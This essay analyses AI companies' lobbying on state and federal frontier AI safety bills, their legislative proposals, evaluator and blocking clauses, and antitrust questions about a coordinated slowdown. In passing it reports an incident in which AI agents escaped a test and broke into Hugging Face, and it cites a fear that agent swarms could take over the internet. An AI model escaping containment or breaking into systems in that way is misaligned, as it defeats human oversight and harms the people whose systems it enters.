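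Anthropic's July proposal gave two examples of possible thresholds: annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending. California set its revenue threshold at $500 million. A company with revenue of $200 million that trained a frontier model would have had to comply under Anthropic's example but escapes the main duties of SB 53. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that burden frontier companies and help smaller competitors. The $100 million figure does not fit that description well, although Anthropic offered it only as a starting point and invited start-ups to suggest others.

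OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. In August 2025 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom that California should treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had little or nothing new to do. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta both lobbied against the bill, although Meta also called it a positive step. Andreessen Horowitz argued that many state AI bills were probably unconstitutional because they regulated commerce between states. After Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, conceded that parts of it took start-ups' needs into account, but said it could still squeeze them out and entrench the largest companies.

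### David Sacks's accusation

Two weeks after the signing, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. He compared advanced AI systems to creatures whose makers do not fully understand their behavior. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

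Clark told Bloomberg that he found the attack perplexing, since Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei wrote on October 21 that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard, that SB 53 exempted every company with revenue under $500 million, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

The exemption is a good answer to the charge that SB 53 hurts start-ups. A start-up below the threshold does not have to publish a framework, and Sacks did not name a clause that would hurt one. The point about customers is weaker. Start-ups that build products on Anthropic's models are its customers, but those that train their own models are its competitors, and a company could want more customers and fewer competitors. Sacks was also complaining about far more than SB 53. State legislators introduced hundreds of AI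 bills in 2025, many of them on uses of AI such as hiring, and some would have applied to small businesses. But Anthropic had not asked for most of these bills.

Neither reply could settle the question of motive, and Sacks repeated his charge in August 2026. In a post on X that month, Amodei wrote that the tests he favored would be stricter for the most advanced models than for those behind them, which would help challengers. Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency would "create long queues" of models awaiting approval (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). This objection was stronger than his first because Anthropic by then supported government tests before release, not only disclosure. Under Amodei's proposal, the queue would mostly delay the leaders, but a challenger would join it on reaching the frontier, which is when it becomes a serious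 competitor.

### New York and Illinois

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models. It required them to have a safety plan and report incidents promptly, and it barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

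Clark said that month that Anthropic had no official position, but he criticized the bill as too broad. He worried that large fines for technical mistakes would endanger smaller companies. Bores, the bill's sponsor, replied that it did not apply to small companies. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz called the bill stupid, and the AI Alliance, an industry group whose members include Meta and IBM, sent legislators its own written objections.

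Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. The changes set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, removed the ban on risky releases, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then welcomed the act, but by then it was settled and much weaker, so their praise is poor evidence of what they would have supported in June.

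Illinois's SB 315 is a better test, because both companies took a position while legislators could still change the bill. It follows the California and New York laws in most respects, including the $500 million threshold. As Dougherty reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the bill gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California had dropped.

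OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, objected to the audits because no national standards existed for auditors to apply. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the law takes effect in January 2027, but many of its duties don't begin until 2028.

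The audits check only whether a company has followed its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. A developer with a vague framework would find the audit easiest to pass.

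OpenAI also changed its approach to state laws with the Illinois bill. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still thought the federal government was best placed to lead, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a national direction. After the signing, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) described the three states' laws as steps toward a common baseline. OpenAI had feared a patchwork of state rules, and the Illinois law added little to it because it largely copied the other two.

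### The federal proposals

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and least prescriptive of the bills. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23. That version covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and put additional duties on developers whose AI spending over the previous 36 months passed certain amounts (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The largest developers had to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents. The Commerce Department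 could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's deployment (Whitford, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Early praise for the bill came from campaigners and policy researchers. *What They're Saying*, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes ten supporters, none of them an AI developer. One of the ten, Charlie Bullock, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". If the bill had promised to protect the largest developers from competition, its sponsors should have had little trouble finding one to praise it.

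In September, OpenAI came to support part of the FRONTIER Act. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Six days later, he backed the act's independent audits. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, from CBS News, reported that OpenAI had never before supported a federal mandate of this kind. The company was under pressure to show that it accepted oversight because its agents had escaped from a test in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident cannot explain OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill, which came earlier.

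OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about which federal bill to support. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that Anthropic joined Democrats and safety groups in doubting those talks, because they might let the industry police itself. A month later, Anthropic's own draft leaked, and Hashim judged that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. Two large developers that wanted the same protection from competitors would presumably have found it easier to agree.

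Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This amounts to a licensing requirement, and it is closer than any of the state laws to what Altman requested in 2023. Hashim and colleagues say it would effectively write the Trump administration's current practice into law.

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline in November and a draft text on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models, even before the companies used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. A federal AI office could limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling"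 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy, a Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Most of the bill's measures would begin only after 18 months.

The texts of MONITOR and SAFE were only days old on December 4, too new to score companies' positions on them fairly. MONITOR will be an especially good test of the moat theory because it includes licensing, the rule most likely to produce a moat.

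### Hits and misses

The table compares the theory's predictions with positions that companies and investors took in their own names before a bill's outcome was decided. A dash means no such position is clear enough to score. Microsoft has no row because its role is hard to separate from that of TechNet and the other trade associations it belongs to.

| | Predicted | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act |
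|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support | Opposed: miss | Opposed: miss | – | Supported: hit | Supported parts: mixed |
| Anthropic | Support | Leaned in favor after changes: mixed | Supported: hit | Criticized, no official position: mixed | Supported: hit | – |
| Google | Support | Opposed: miss | – | – | – | – |
| Meta | Support | Opposed: miss | Lobbied against it, also praised it: mixed | – | – | – |
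| Musk (xAI) | Support | Supported: hit | – | – | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Oppose | Opposed: hit | Opposed: hit | Opposed: hit | – | – |
| Y Combinator | Oppose | Opposed: hit | – | – | – | – |

The theory's predictions were correct in eight cases, wrong in four and mixed in four. All four predictions about investors were correct, but they are weak evidence for the theory because an investor who simply dislikes regulation would have taken the same positions. Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in OpenAI and xAI, so it did not represent only small companies.

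For the developers alone, the theory's predictions produced four hits, four misses and four mixed results, which is about as accurate as guessing. The sample is small, and a stricter reader could count several of the mixed results as hits or misses. If all four counted as hits, the theory would be right in eight of twelve cases.

The differences between bills are more informative than the total. A costlier rule should protect large developers better from competition, so they should have been keenest on SB 1047, but three of the four failed predictions concern that bill. Both developers that took a position on the Illinois bill supported it, although its $500 million exemption meant it gave them almost no advantage over start-ups.

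### Why the predictions failed

The exemptions explain part of this. As in the invented market described earlier, a law that exempts small developers doesn't help a large one take sales from them. Salop and Scheffman's theory, applied to the actual thresholds, would therefore predict indifference or mild opposition from OpenAI, Google and Meta. On this reading, their opposition to SB 1047 counts against the popular version of the moat theory but not against the economics behind it. But the same reasoning makes the cases that seemed to fit the moat theory harder to explain, because it implies that Anthropic had no competitive reason to support SB 53 and that neither company had one to support the Illinois bill.

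Fear of liability explains companies' positions on SB 1047 better than their positions on SB 53. Under SB 1047, the fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or $30 million for a model trained with $300 million of computation. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. Victims' lawyers could also have cited SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care in much larger lawsuits. This explanation fits Meta, which could not control what others did with its models. It fits Anthropic less well, because Anthropic asked in its July 2024 letter for more reliance on liability after a disaster and less supervision before one.

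But OpenAI opposed SB 53 too, and neither liability nor the direct cost of compliance seems large enough to explain why. Its stated concern was a patchwork of state laws. Complying with fifty similar laws would cost about $14 million at Rinehart's highest first-year estimate ($283,000 each, at the lower wage), which OpenAI could easily afford. Contradictory laws could cost far more, especially if a single state could delay a release. OpenAI's later support for Illinois's near-copy of existing laws is consistent with this concern, but also with wanting to make a mild standard permanent before anyone passes a strict one.

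The best single explanation may be that developers support a bill once it requires little more than they already do. SB 53 largely turned Anthropic's existing practice into law. By the spring of 2026, OpenAI had to comply with California's law and was preparing for New York's, so it was already working on most of what the Illinois bill required. The annual audits were new, but they only check whether a company follows its own framework. Audits are also becoming hard to avoid. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, so a developer that endorses an audit law now gives up less than it would have in 2024.

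This explanation also has exceptions. OpenAI opposed SB 53 although it already had a safety framework, and Musk supported SB 1047 although xAI had not published one. His support makes more sense if he believed what he had been saying about AI for years, or if he thought the bill would burden OpenAI more than him.

The large developers may still be seeking an advantage elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. As explained earlier, restricting those models could greatly benefit developers of closed ones, and a revenue exemption would not remove that benefit if the rule applied to the model itself.

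## Which clauses favour large developers, and how could they be redrafted?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written detailed proposals for a federal AI law. A few of their clauses would favor large developers over challengers, mainly those on copying, government purchasing and writing safety tests. The clauses that drew the most anger, on outside evaluators and on blocking dangerous models, would instead be too lenient on all large developers, including the one that proposed them.

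These two complaints can require conflicting fixes, although critics often treat them as one. A clause that keeps rivals out should cover fewer companies or cost them less. Strengthening a weak clause usually makes it more expensive for rivals too.

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June, eight days after OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints OpenAI's text with comments on each provision. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, put much of the framework into legal language. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) dates the draft's last edit to September 29. In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models.

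| | Anthropic's framework (June) | OpenAI's blueprint (June) | Anthropic's draft bill (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Developers above 10^25 FLOP with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Large developers and the most capable models, without figures | Developers above 10^25 FLOP, with a $500 million revenue test |
| **Who checks them** | An evaluator the developer hires; government might license, rate or assign evaluators | CAISI, plus an annual auditor the developer hires | Evaluators who certify themselves |
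| **Who can block a model** | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Nobody | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| **State frontier laws** | Stay unless the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Give way to the federal law | Give way to the federal law |
| **Liability** | Compliance gives no immunity | No blanket immunity | State common law remains |

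### The exchange between Baker, Amodei and Sacks

In August 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's proposals in an exchange on X with the technology investor Gavin Baker. Baker had accepted a correction of a rumor about the company, but wrote that "very serious people" in Silicon Valley had believed it because it was consistent with Amodei's public messaging. Amodei replied that people there tend to treat regulation, regulatory capture and concentrated power as the same thing, and that they underrate how much fair institutions can spread power. He wrote that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people far better than mob justice does.

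Amodei's main evidence was the exemptions for small companies and the stricter tests for the most advanced models. He also wanted any agreed slowdown to exempt companies that were catching up, including developers of open-weight models. Sacks replied with his objection about queues, comparing the agency Amodei wanted to a "DMV", a state motor vehicle office known for long lines.

Amodei was talking about who has to comply, and Sacks about how long they would have to wait, so both could be right. Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power regardless of the law, because the best models need so much computation. In his view, open-weight models help only somewhat, since they shift power to whoever has the most chips. If he is right, small legal barriers matter more, because few other challengers could replace one that gave up.

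### Who has to comply

Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that exceed both a computation threshold and a financial one. The computation threshold is a tenth of California's, low enough to cover Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model that SB 1047 would have missed. But a start-up that exceeds it stays exempt until its AI revenue passes $500 million or its AI research spending passes $1 billion a year. This exemption supports Amodei's claim, which is also consistent with Anthropic's 2025 statement praising SB 53 for sparing start-ups unnecessary burdens.

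The spending test closes a gap in California's law. A laboratory that had raised $3 billion and sold nothing would escape that law's main duties, however powerful its models were. The framework would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion in a year. This would burden a challenger, but even $10 million in compliance costs would be at most 1 percent of its research budget.

The phrase "AI-derived revenue" is a bigger problem because it favors diversified companies. Suppose a bank with total sales of $100 billion earns $300 million from AI and spends $800 million a year on AI research. It could train a frontier model and have no obligations under the framework, while an AI company with $510 million in sales would have to comply fully. Companies could also dispute which revenue comes from AI, for instance when a model improves the advertising on a social network. California avoids both problems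 by counting the total revenue of a developer and its affiliates. A law that combined California's revenue test with Anthropic's spending test would cover large companies of every kind and still exempt start-ups.

OpenAI wants a law that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but its blueprint gives no thresholds. Khan objects that audits and tests would still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the top tier. How much harm they do depends on where the threshold is and who pays. The discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Congress could remove much of the burden, and soften the sudden jump in costs at the threshold, by paying for a company's first evaluation and phasing in its other duties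 over a year or two.

Any fixed threshold will go out of date. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and suggests a capability threshold may eventually make sense because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Regular reviews would keep the law current, but each one would give companies another chance to lobby. Khan warns that an agency that updates its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party, which here means the large developers. American administrative law normally requires public comment and a reasoned basis for each change to a binding rule, and Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves this process out.

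Congress could also let the agency change the computing threshold but keep control of the financial thresholds, so that routine revisions could not extend the law to start-ups. But a small company with a dangerous model would remain exempt. The law could require such a company only to submit the model for a publicly funded government test before release. The agency would first have to find out about the model, and a start-up may not know that its model is dangerous or may prefer not to check.

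The penalties Anthropic proposes are clearly better for small companies than California's, because they would rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.002 percent for one that earns $50 billion.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's framework, each large developer would have to start using at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would read the company's unredacted risk report, examine its most capable models and question it about its safeguards. It would then publish a review noting any disagreement with the company about the level of risk. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns freely.

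Anthropic expected some companies to shop for lenient evaluators. It suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. The draft bill is much weaker. Hashim reports that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

This clause would do little to protect large developers from competition, because a challenger could buy a cheap audit as easily as Anthropic could. It would harm the public and any company that paid for a serious audit but could not show its customers the difference. The obvious fix is to restore what the framework suggested. The House discussion draft already included one part of that, by having CAISI license the organizations that audit developers.

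OpenAI's blueprint has a similar weakness, because each developer would choose and pay its own annual auditor. Khan asks why the government shouldn't do the work itself. Private assessors are useful when there are too many assessments for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Staffing would be difficult, because the people who can evaluate frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, which pay more than the government does. An agency that hired them would need rules on conflicts of interest and a waiting period before they could return to those companies.

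If private evaluators examine developers, a common fund could pay them, so that none depends on the company it examines. Anthropic mentions such a fund but gives no formula for contributions, which matters for competition. Suppose two developers, with revenues of $60 billion and $600 million, share a cost of $20 million. Equal shares would cost the smaller company $10 million, or 1.7 percent of its revenue. Shares in proportion to revenue would cost it about $200,000. The larger company would then provide 99 percent of the money and could weaken the evaluators by threatening to leave the fund, unless the law made payment compulsory.

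Another remedy is to license private regulators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei accepts either a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects, an approach he calls "regulatory markets". In August he also supported Hassabis's idea of a body like FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Private regulators can hire faster and pay better than an agency. But if they compete for developers' business, they have a reason to be lenient, so the government must be willing to withdraw their licenses. A single body funded by its members' fees may defer most to its largest members. Very strict licensing could also leave so few evaluators that the biggest developers booked all their time.

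Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, and he notes that Anthropic has already begun working with them. Such a law would therefore cost Anthropic less than it would cost a competitor that has not. This advantage is probably small and temporary, because the White House has encouraged similar steps across the industry.

### Who writes the tests

OpenAI's plan for measuring risk may give large developers their most lasting advantage. CAISI would develop test methods with frontier developers and rely partly on the developers' own measurements. One priority would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan calls control of this measurement "the most durable point of leverage in the whole framework", because whoever defines a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. A company that helped design a test will probably find it cheap to run.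 A challenger that builds its models differently might have to change its methods just to produce the required numbers.

A performance standard would reduce this advantage. For example, a law could forbid releasing a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and let developers choose how to prevent this. But someone would still have to measure the result, and Khan points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control, self-improvement, or even dangerous cyber and biological capabilities.

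Until they do, Congress will probably have to require particular procedures. Khan would let companies contribute their expertise, but would have CAISI publish its methods, get outsiders to validate them and keep the final decision. CAISI could also accept any other test that a licensed evaluator judged at least as good. This would help unconventional developers, but it would also give lenient evaluators more discretion.

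A clause on government purchasing also favours established companies. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. The safety rationale is sensible, but Khan warns that the government could end up buying from a short list of incumbents.

OpenAI's deadline rule, which lets a developer release a model if CAISI fails to evaluate it in time, increases the danger. A challenger still waiting for evaluation could then sell to the public but apparently not to the government, while an incumbent with an older, evaluated model could sell to both. Congress could let a licensed private evaluator assess the model when CAISI is late, or let agencies use it temporarily for low-risk work.

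### When the government can block a model

Anthropic's public and private texts differ most on blocking. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a short summary of the framework, the company asked for government powers that went beyond current law and every proposal then in Congress. The framework lists four grounds for action:

- The developer has not completed or published its required reports or evaluations.
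- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The risk assessment or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

An agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models until it corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also offered Congress several ways to limit this power, such as making the agency go to court.

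The draft bill used that limit and added others. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Rijo reports that a halt would last 45 days. Cimino said the draft translated the framework for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything Anthropic wants in law. Mowshowitz answered that circulating a draft shows what a company would settle for.

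These limits would protect a challenger's model as much as Anthropic's, so they would not keep competitors out. Leading developers would gain most, because their models are likely to become dangerous first. Hashim attributes the clause to Anthropic's experience of a "capricious executive branch". That fear is reasonable, and it also matters for competition, because officials who could block a company's model for political reasons could drive its customers to a rival.

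The framework already contains most of what a better clause needs. It would allow emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them, and it would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. Congress could add an instruction to weigh the harm of leaving the model available, which Calvin found missing from the draft. Cimino compared Anthropic's approach to workplace safety law, but Mowshowitz points out that under that law the government can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

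A halt of any length does the most harm to a company with only one product. A developer that earns $600 million a year from a single model would lose about $74 million in sales during a 45-day halt, while a larger developer could move its customers to another model. An order should therefore cover only the dangerous version or capability whenever that is enough to protect the public.

OpenAI's blueprint gives no one the power to block a release. CAISI would test the most capable models and recommend precautions, and developers would publish the findings and make their own decisions. The deadline rule protects well against the queue Sacks feared. But Khan observes that the rule has the least force when CAISI is busiest, and that a lawsuit after a catastrophe cannot undo the damage.

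Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or giving CAISI enough money to finish on time. An extension would bring back some of the queue, but CAISI could limit the delay by extending only once, for a fixed period, and only when early tests had found something worrying.

### How much harm counts

Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino said the company had taken this threshold directly from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the threshold to decide which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while the draft also uses it to decide when the government may step in. A model almost certain to kill 40 people would fall below the threshold, while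 one with a much smaller chance of killing 60 might meet it.

All large developers would benefit from the high threshold, and a lower one would not hurt start-ups that the law exempts. Again, the problem is a weak clause rather than a barrier to rivals. Congress could set a lower threshold for reporting and investigation, and let a court weigh both the likelihood and the size of the harm before blocking a model. But the likelihood of an event that has never happened is hard to estimate, so developers and the government would probably fight over it in court. Mowshowitz notes that any threshold is a compromise, but thinks recent incidents have strengthened the case for a lower one.

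### State laws and lawsuits

The federal law that OpenAI wants would override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". Khan worries that preemption could take effect at once, while CAISI might need years to develop its tests and build up a supply of qualified assessors. California's law, which is already in force, could stop applying before anything replaced it. Khan also expects years of litigation over what counts as the same risk.

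Anthropic's framework has a stricter condition for preemption and would resolve doubtful cases in favor of the states. The October draft is hard to reconcile with that condition. Hashim reports that the draft would override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. By the end of November, Amodei had moved back towards the framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as wanting a federal law to be mostly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

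Preempting these laws would do little for start-ups, which are mostly exempt already. Large developers could file one set of reports instead of several, and would no longer have to worry about a state passing a stricter law. The single set of reports is harmless, and Congress could preserve that benefit by letting one federal report satisfy every state while leaving states free to add safety duties.

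If Congress wants broader preemption, it could delay the start until federal evaluators are ready to work, which would give companies a reason to help the agency get started. The House discussion draft instead limited preemption to three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. An expiry date limits the damage from a weak law, although companies could lobby for an extension.

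The main danger to competition in the liability clauses is a *safe harbour*, which protects a company from lawsuits if it has complied with the law. It would favour large developers if only companies covered by the law could use it, because a start-up exempt from the paperwork could still have to defend a lawsuit that a larger company could get dismissed.

Anthropic's framework rules out a blanket safe harbor, since compliance would bring neither immunity nor a presumption against liability. OpenAI also opposes blanket safe harbors, but Khan finds its wording too vague to apply. It doesn't define "severe harms" or explain how careful a company has to be. Congress could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, though not conclusive evidence, and let exempt companies follow the same rules voluntarily and cite that in court. Redrafting the liability clause would not remove the advantage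 large companies get from having better lawyers.

### Copying and open-weight models

The clause in Anthropic's framework that looks most like protection from competitors concerns *distillation*, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Distillation lets a company copy some of an expensive model's abilities cheaply. Anthropic wants large developers to watch for unauthorized distillation and to have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. The clause has a safety rationale, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But distillation also helps challengers catch up, so the large developers would be exchanging information about companies that threaten their sales.

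A narrower clause would cover only copying that transfers one of the dangerous capabilities in the framework, or that involves fraud or a break-in. Reports would go to the government, which could warn other developers when there was a real danger. This would leave ordinary commercial copying to contracts and the courts. The weakness is that the government might pass on a warning too late to stop an attack under way.

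OpenAI makes a similar but broader request. It wants legal certainty for developers that share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. Khan reads this as a request for an antitrust exemption. Existing cybersecurity exemptions cover narrow technical data about attacks, so they are poor precedents for letting competitors discuss how they test and release their products.

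Open-weight models are the hardest case. Some of the companies' proposals would burden them less than closed models, but others would be harder for open developers to meet. Khan points out that OpenAI's incident-reporting proposal would in effect exempt open models, because it depends on developers being able to see how people use their models. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases order a company to restrict access to a released model, which an open developer could not do. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open-weight models, but he supports testing them as they approach the frontier.

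A fairer law would require open developers to do only what they can. They would have to test a model before release, without its removable safeguards, but would not have to monitor or recall it afterwards. The government could pay for the test if the developer earned little from the model.

This wouldn't remove the whole advantage of closed models. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon once its safeguards are gone, the law would have to prevent the release of its weights, but a company could still sell supervised access to an equally capable model. That company would profit from the rule even if nobody had written it for that purpose. Congress can limit the advantage by applying the rule only to capabilities dangerous enough to justify it and lifting the rule when defences improve.

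## Would an agreed slowdown be a safety measure or a cartel?

The AI safety bills would have a government set the rules. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the leading AI companies also agree among themselves on safety standards and on how fast to improve their models, and he asked the US government to permit it. A company would want such an agreement if it feared a catastrophe, or if it was tired of spending billions to keep up with its rivals.

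### What competition law forbids and allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. An agreement to improve products more slowly can do similar harm. Customers wait longer for better products, and each company has less reason to cut prices because it no longer fears that a rival will suddenly overtake it.

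A good cause is not much of a defense to an antitrust claim. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers, which ran a joint program on pollution controls, for agreeing not to compete in developing them. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing. In the *Professional Engineers* case of 1978, an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is harmful. One of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may stop courts from weighing the safety benefits of an AI slowdown against the competition it would suppress.

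Antitrust law still allows a good deal. Any company may slow down on its own. Under a test called the rule of reason, competitors may cooperate, for instance on technical standards, if a court would find that the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources as possible forms of cooperation. Companies may also lobby together for a law that hurts their rivals, under a rule that comes partly from *Pennington*, the mining case that Salop and Scheffman cited.

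A company that is unsure whether an agreement is legal can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, stating whether the department intends to sue, or ask the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for an advisory opinion. An article in Just Security objects that these procedures often take months, which is too slow in an emergency. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests.

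### The letter and the essay

By June 2026 Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had warned that antitrust law might prevent one. On July 28 employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web reported 1,134 signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

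The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research (AI development done by AI). They did not call for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to panic in a crisis. Another signer, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, which is the approach antitrust lawyers would worry about most.

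Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wanted to slow down partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors. He also feared a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in by more capable agents, and wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the whole internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment. Now he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger, though he was not asking companies to stop training models.

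His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
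- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed at once to the first step, hosting evaluators in its offices, whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings, according to Constantin (2026), *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. This step needs no antitrust permission because it is one company's decision about its own offices.

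Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. Such a waiver, called an exemption, lets competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. Constantin points out that an American waiver would not cover Europe, where the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004.

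The third step would involve governments, so antitrust law matters less. But Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it negotiates. Those controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get advanced chips, which helps protect the American companies' lead, whatever else the controls achieve.

### What the other companies said

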